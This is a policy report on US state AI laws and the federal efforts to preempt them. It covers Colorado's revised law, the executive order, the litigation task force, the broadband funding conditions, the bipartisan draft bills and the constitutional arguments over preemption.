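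SB 189 keeps the parts of the old law that people affected by a decision are most likely to notice. A company must tell them that it uses AI in the decision and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain the AI's role. They can ask the company to correct inaccurate data, and can have a person reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, a requirement that expires in 2030.

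Colorado dropped the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. A woman turned down for a job can still learn that software ranked her, but the employer no longer has to check whether the software ranks women lower in general. She is unlikely to discover that herself, because a pattern of bias appears only across many decisions. Existing discrimination laws still apply, and SB 189 divides liability between developer and deployer by fault, but both depend on someone first finding the discrimination.

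EPIC and two other consumer groups urged the state to adopt stronger rules under the new law. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear, and complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of their cost. That complaint is fair, because so much of the debate has relied on an assumed 1 per cent.

The Colorado case offers little evidence about the cost of differing laws. The 2024 Act never took effect, so nobody could observe the cost of complying with it. Colorado was also the only state with a comprehensive law of this kind, and Polis complained about that law's complexity. Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece published by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, says the Act's passage helped cause a "tech-exodus". If so, companies left because of what they expected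 the law to do. The piece also mentions a possible loss of $5.5 billion in GDP and 30,000 jobs, figures that match the Common Sense Institute's model.

The case is better evidence that changing a law repeatedly wastes money. A company that prepared for February 2026 saw the date moved to June, and then saw the duties it had prepared for replaced with different ones. Congress could cause the same waste by passing a law and rewriting it two years later.

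Laws can also be inconsistent within a single state. The Colorado Privacy Act already gives people rights over automated profiling in many of the decisions that SB 189 covers, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that SB 189 does not specify how the two laws fit together. If a federal law displaced only state AI statutes, companies could still have to follow the state privacy rules, along with any duties Congress added.

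## Whether federal law should replace state AI laws

CCIA asks for "a consistent national approach", which could mean several quite different federal policies. Some would leave nearly every state AI law in force. As of early December 2026, Congress had adopted none of them, and the leading bills would let states keep stricter rules.

### Five ways to limit state laws

Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Suppose Congress passed a law that required safety frameworks and incident reports but no audits. Illinois could keep its audit requirement if the federal law set a minimum standard. If the law instead set a maximum that states could not exceed, the audit requirement would no longer apply, and developers would follow the same rules in every state.

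A moratorium would stop Illinois from enforcing its law for a fixed period, whether or not Congress passed any rules to replace it. The federal government can also pressure a state without displacing its law, by making funding conditional on the state dropping the audit requirement or by asking a court to strike the requirement down.

| Form | What happens to state laws | What companies face |
|---|---|---|
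| Federal minimum | Stricter duties survive, such as Illinois's audits or California's time limits on children's chatbots | A national baseline, with differences above it |
| Federal maximum | Stricter duties on the subjects it covers fall, and laws on other subjects survive | One rule for each subject that Congress covers |
| Moratorium | States can't enforce the laws it covers until it ends | No state duties on those subjects for a time, and possibly no federal ones |
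| Funding condition | Each state chooses between its law and the money | Rules that depend on which states need the money |
| Lawsuit | A court decides on one law at a time | Uncertainty about similar laws until higher courts rule |

Only a federal maximum or a moratorium would reliably remove differences between states. A federal minimum could even worsen the problem CCIA complains about, because companies would have to follow a federal rule as well as the stricter state ones.

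### The failed moratorium and the executive order

Republicans in Congress first tried a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House put in its 2025 budget bill. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to new federal broadband money. Senators removed it by 99 votes to 1. House Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but gave up in early December because of opposition in both parties.

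On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to list problematic state laws and explore withholding broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. California was the most exposed because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

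The order exempts some subjects, including child safety and data centre infrastructure. Formally, these exemptions limit what the White House may ask Congress to preempt but don't stop the task force from suing. However, ABC News reported that the White House said it wouldn't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

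Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law. The clause does not cover executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal officials, not to state legislatures. In December 2025, Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* criticised major news outlets for reporting that Trump had "blocked" state AI laws.

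A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it the power to do so. The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but it has to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal rule. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so there are few federal rules for a state law to conflict with.

The Justice Department could argue that a state burdens interstate trade by regulating companies that operate nationally. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The Court upheld the ban, which treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike.

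The frontier-model laws also apply equally to local and out-of-state companies, and many of the developers are based in California. The ruling still allows some challenges to laws whose burden on trade clearly exceeds their local benefits. But the government would need good evidence of the laws' costs, and the published estimates are poor.

### The lawsuits and the broadband money so far

The Justice Department has opposed state AI laws in at least two cases, both brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. In April 2026 it joined the challenge to Colorado's AI Act. In August it supported xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It did so by filing a statement of interest, which gives the government's view of a case between other parties.

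ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no indication of having gone to court against a state's AI law. The department had already joined the Colorado case by then, so the report is accurate only if going to court means starting a lawsuit. The Minnesota filing is hard to reconcile with the promise to leave consumer and child protection alone, because children are among the victims of nudification apps.

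The lawsuits have had little effect on the law so far. Colorado has paused enforcement, but it was already replacing its Act when xAI sued. The administration kept using the old Act as an example after that. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

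In November, the Justice Department created another AI task force, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports that it will also be the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Unlike the group that challenges state laws, it targets people who misuse AI.

The funding threat concerns the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 with $42 billion to connect homes and businesses to the internet. Roughly $21 billion was left over after states planned their construction. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, was due to issue a notice in March 2026 linking that money to state AI laws.

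The notice did not appear. At a hearing on 30 June, NTIA head Arielle Roth said the agency had made "no final decision", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September NTIA invited proposals for more construction but left other uses of the money to later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Keith reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) that senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance at the end of that month.

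NTIA had kept states waiting for money whether or not they had AI laws, so the delay was a poor incentive to repeal them.

If NTIA does impose a condition, states have good grounds to challenge it. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants must be clear, related to the purpose of the programme, and not coercive. Representative Doris Matsui of California objected at the hearing that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". The government could cite Roth's remark about a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI to argue that the two are related. Even if they are, that would not give NTIA the power to add a condition that Congress left out.

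NTIA has already imposed a condition of this kind on other state laws. It offered California $1.42 billion to connect 270,000 households and businesses if the state stopped enforcing its internet rules against providers that receive the money. The restriction would last 14 years and cover future laws (Dayen, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, 2026). California took the money but disputed the terms, saying it still wanted to enforce its rules (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026). NTIA did not change its position (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026).

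California's decision suggests that even a large state hostile to the administration finds this much money hard to refuse. A similar promise not to enforce AI laws could suspend the Illinois frontier-model law almost completely, because only the attorney general can enforce it. But families might still be able to sue under the chatbot laws in California and Oregon, which would leave CCIA's members facing the private lawsuits that CCIA most dislikes.

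### Whether the pressure deterred states

Fewer states had enacted AI laws by July 2026 than by the same date in 2025. If the threat to states' broadband funding caused the drop, states with more of that money at stake should have been less likely to pass them.

Babwah Brennen found that, as of 1 July, the 29 states that had enacted AI laws averaged $742 million in BEAD funding, while the other 21 averaged $921 million. One would expect this gap if having more funding at stake deterred states from enacting AI laws, but a few large states account for much of it.

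California had no AI law in July but enacted one in September. Babwah Brennen calculated that counting it among the states with laws would give averages of $874 million for states with laws and $780 million for states without. Those two figures appear to be swapped, because the total for all 50 states stays the same only if they are reversed. With the figures reversed, states without laws still have more at stake on average, but the gap falls from $179 million to $94 million.

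Texas has the largest allocation of any state, about $3.3 billion, and is one of four states whose legislatures had no regular session in 2026. Assuming none of the four enacted an AI law, leaving them out reduces the gap to roughly $30 million, which is too small to be evidence of deterrence. Babwah Brennen also found no simple pattern by party or broadband funding.

The comparison has other limits:

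- It uses each state's whole allocation, although the order threatened only the money left after construction.
- A hundred million dollars matters more to Vermont than to Florida, and the averages don't adjust for the size of a state's budget.
- Other states may have acted after 1 July, since ten legislatures were still in session.
- It counts a state as undeterred if it passed any AI law, even if its legislators dropped a stronger one.

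The last of these matters most, because pressure is more likely to change a bill than to stop a state from legislating at all. Doug Fiefia dropped a Utah bill on children's safety under pressure from the White House and industry, even though the order supposedly exempted that subject. His decision is better evidence of deterrence than any of the averages.

States also turned towards child safety and data centres in 2026. Babwah Brennen suggests that the exemptions may have reassured legislators that they could safely regulate these subjects, but thinks lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and anger about electricity bills would probably have drawn attention to both anyway.

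Illinois had particular reason to worry about federal pressure because, on 30 June, it and California were the only states whose final broadband plans NTIA had not approved. Roth denied that NTIA was holding California's application to a different standard. Governor Pritzker signed the frontier-model law six days later. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, had already dismissed Trump's threat, telling the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent". Federal pressure probably weakened some bills and stopped a few, but many states continued to legislate.

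### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

The administration needs Congress to displace state laws directly. In the National Policy Framework of March 2026, the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that were inconsistent with the administration's approach. It also asked for federal laws to protect children, intellectual property and free speech.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most detailed attempt at a compromise, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The 269-page draft would bar states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

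Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would replace state duties with federal ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification organisations, which check developers' work. These rules overlap with much of what the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover. The draft could preempt all three states' laws, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. It would not preempt generally applicable laws or those that apply after a model's release, such as chatbot laws.

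The draft would displace the frontier-model laws, which are nearly identical and affect few companies, but keep the chatbot laws, which differ more and affect many. That is nearly the opposite of what a company worried about differing state laws would want. The draft makes more sense as a way to put the federal government in charge of the most dangerous models.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. Erin Houchin, a Republican who supports the draft, said it would prevent "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" while letting states protect children. MeriTalk reported that Liz Shuler, president of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, called any attempt to limit what states can do about workers' safety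 unacceptable.

Congress made little further progress before the election. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Senators' proposals included John Kennedy's AI "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, but the Senate had no timetable for voting on them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

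A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also wanted Congress to establish a comprehensive AI framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). A state can want a federal framework and still want to keep its own laws.

### Congress after the midterms

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concluded that the result upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. From January, Republicans will need Democratic votes to pass a preemption law.

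Democrats will also struggle to pass a strong federal law alone because Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

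By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, who compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
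| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

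The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

In June, Trahan supported a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, but her revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, who co-led the original version of the bill, has not formally signed on to the new one. Removing preemption may have made the bill easier for Democrats to support, but Republicans wanted preemption in return for federal regulation.

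Under any of these bills, a frontier developer would have federal duties and could still have state ones. There could be less duplication in California, New York and Illinois, whose laws let a suitable federal standard replace some state duties. But Illinois accepts only a standard with independent audits, and it is unclear whether the checks in FRONTIER and MONITOR would qualify.

If the current Congress does not pass the three proposals before it ends in January, they will expire and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

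The administration's actions may make an agreement easier. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the administration already controls releases. They also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. That is a year before Illinois's audit duty begins, so a federal approach may also require the kind of audits that CCIA opposed in Illinois.

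### The arguments for and against preemption

Preemption has a firm constitutional basis, because the Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states and a model offered across the country is clearly part of that trade. Congress also represents everyone affected when a developer applies one state's rule nationwide.

Defenders of state laws can reply that Congress's power to preempt them doesn't by itself justify doing so. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court accepted that a large state may set conditions on what companies sell there, even if producers elsewhere change their methods. Companies also choose whether to apply a state's rule nationally. The reply is weaker for models that people can download anywhere, since the developer has little control over where people use them.

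Opponents of a moratorium also have a constitutional argument. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. To preempt state law validly, a federal law has to regulate private parties. A moratorium with no federal rules for AI companies looks rather like an order to the states.

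Congress could probably write a law that avoids this problem. The Court in *Murphy* distinguished the law that deregulated airlines, which prevents states from regulating fares, because it read that law as giving airlines a right to operate subject only to federal limits. Congress could give AI developers a similar right, and the argument against the statute would be even weaker if it also imposed federal duties on them.

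National security is a better practical reason for preemption than the cost of differing state laws, which may be modest. The federal government has intelligence about foreign threats and more expertise in testing whether models could be used in weapons or cyberattacks, and the states would struggle to reproduce either.

However, the federal government can test models without overriding state laws. A developer can report a safety incident to Illinois while a federal agency examines the same model. Preemption would be easier to justify if a state tried to decide which models developers may release, since that decision could conflict with a federal one, but none of the three frontier-model laws does this.

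Opponents also argue that states correct their mistakes faster than Congress does. Colorado replaced its AI Act within two years, and California rewrote its rules on children's chatbots within one. If a federal maximum became outdated, states could not fill the gap. Supporters can answer that frequent changes are expensive for companies, and that Congress could let an agency update the rules or make the preemption expire. The Great American AI Act draft limited preemption to three years, which would at least have forced Congress to return to the subject.

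A federal law could also create new disputes about which state laws it displaces. The June draft distinguishes between developing AI and using it, but many state duties involve both. In California, Adam's Law requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a chatbot, and the state's labelling law requires companies to build hidden disclosures into image generators. Lawyers could argue for years about whether these laws regulate development, and companies would have to decide in the meantime whether to comply.

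Congress could avoid much of this by naming the duties it wants to replace, such as incident reports and safety frameworks, and leaving the rest alone. Delaying preemption until the federal duties took effect would prevent a period without rules. Frontier developers would then have a single standard on catastrophic risk, but a company with a chatbot or a hiring tool would still have to follow different state laws.
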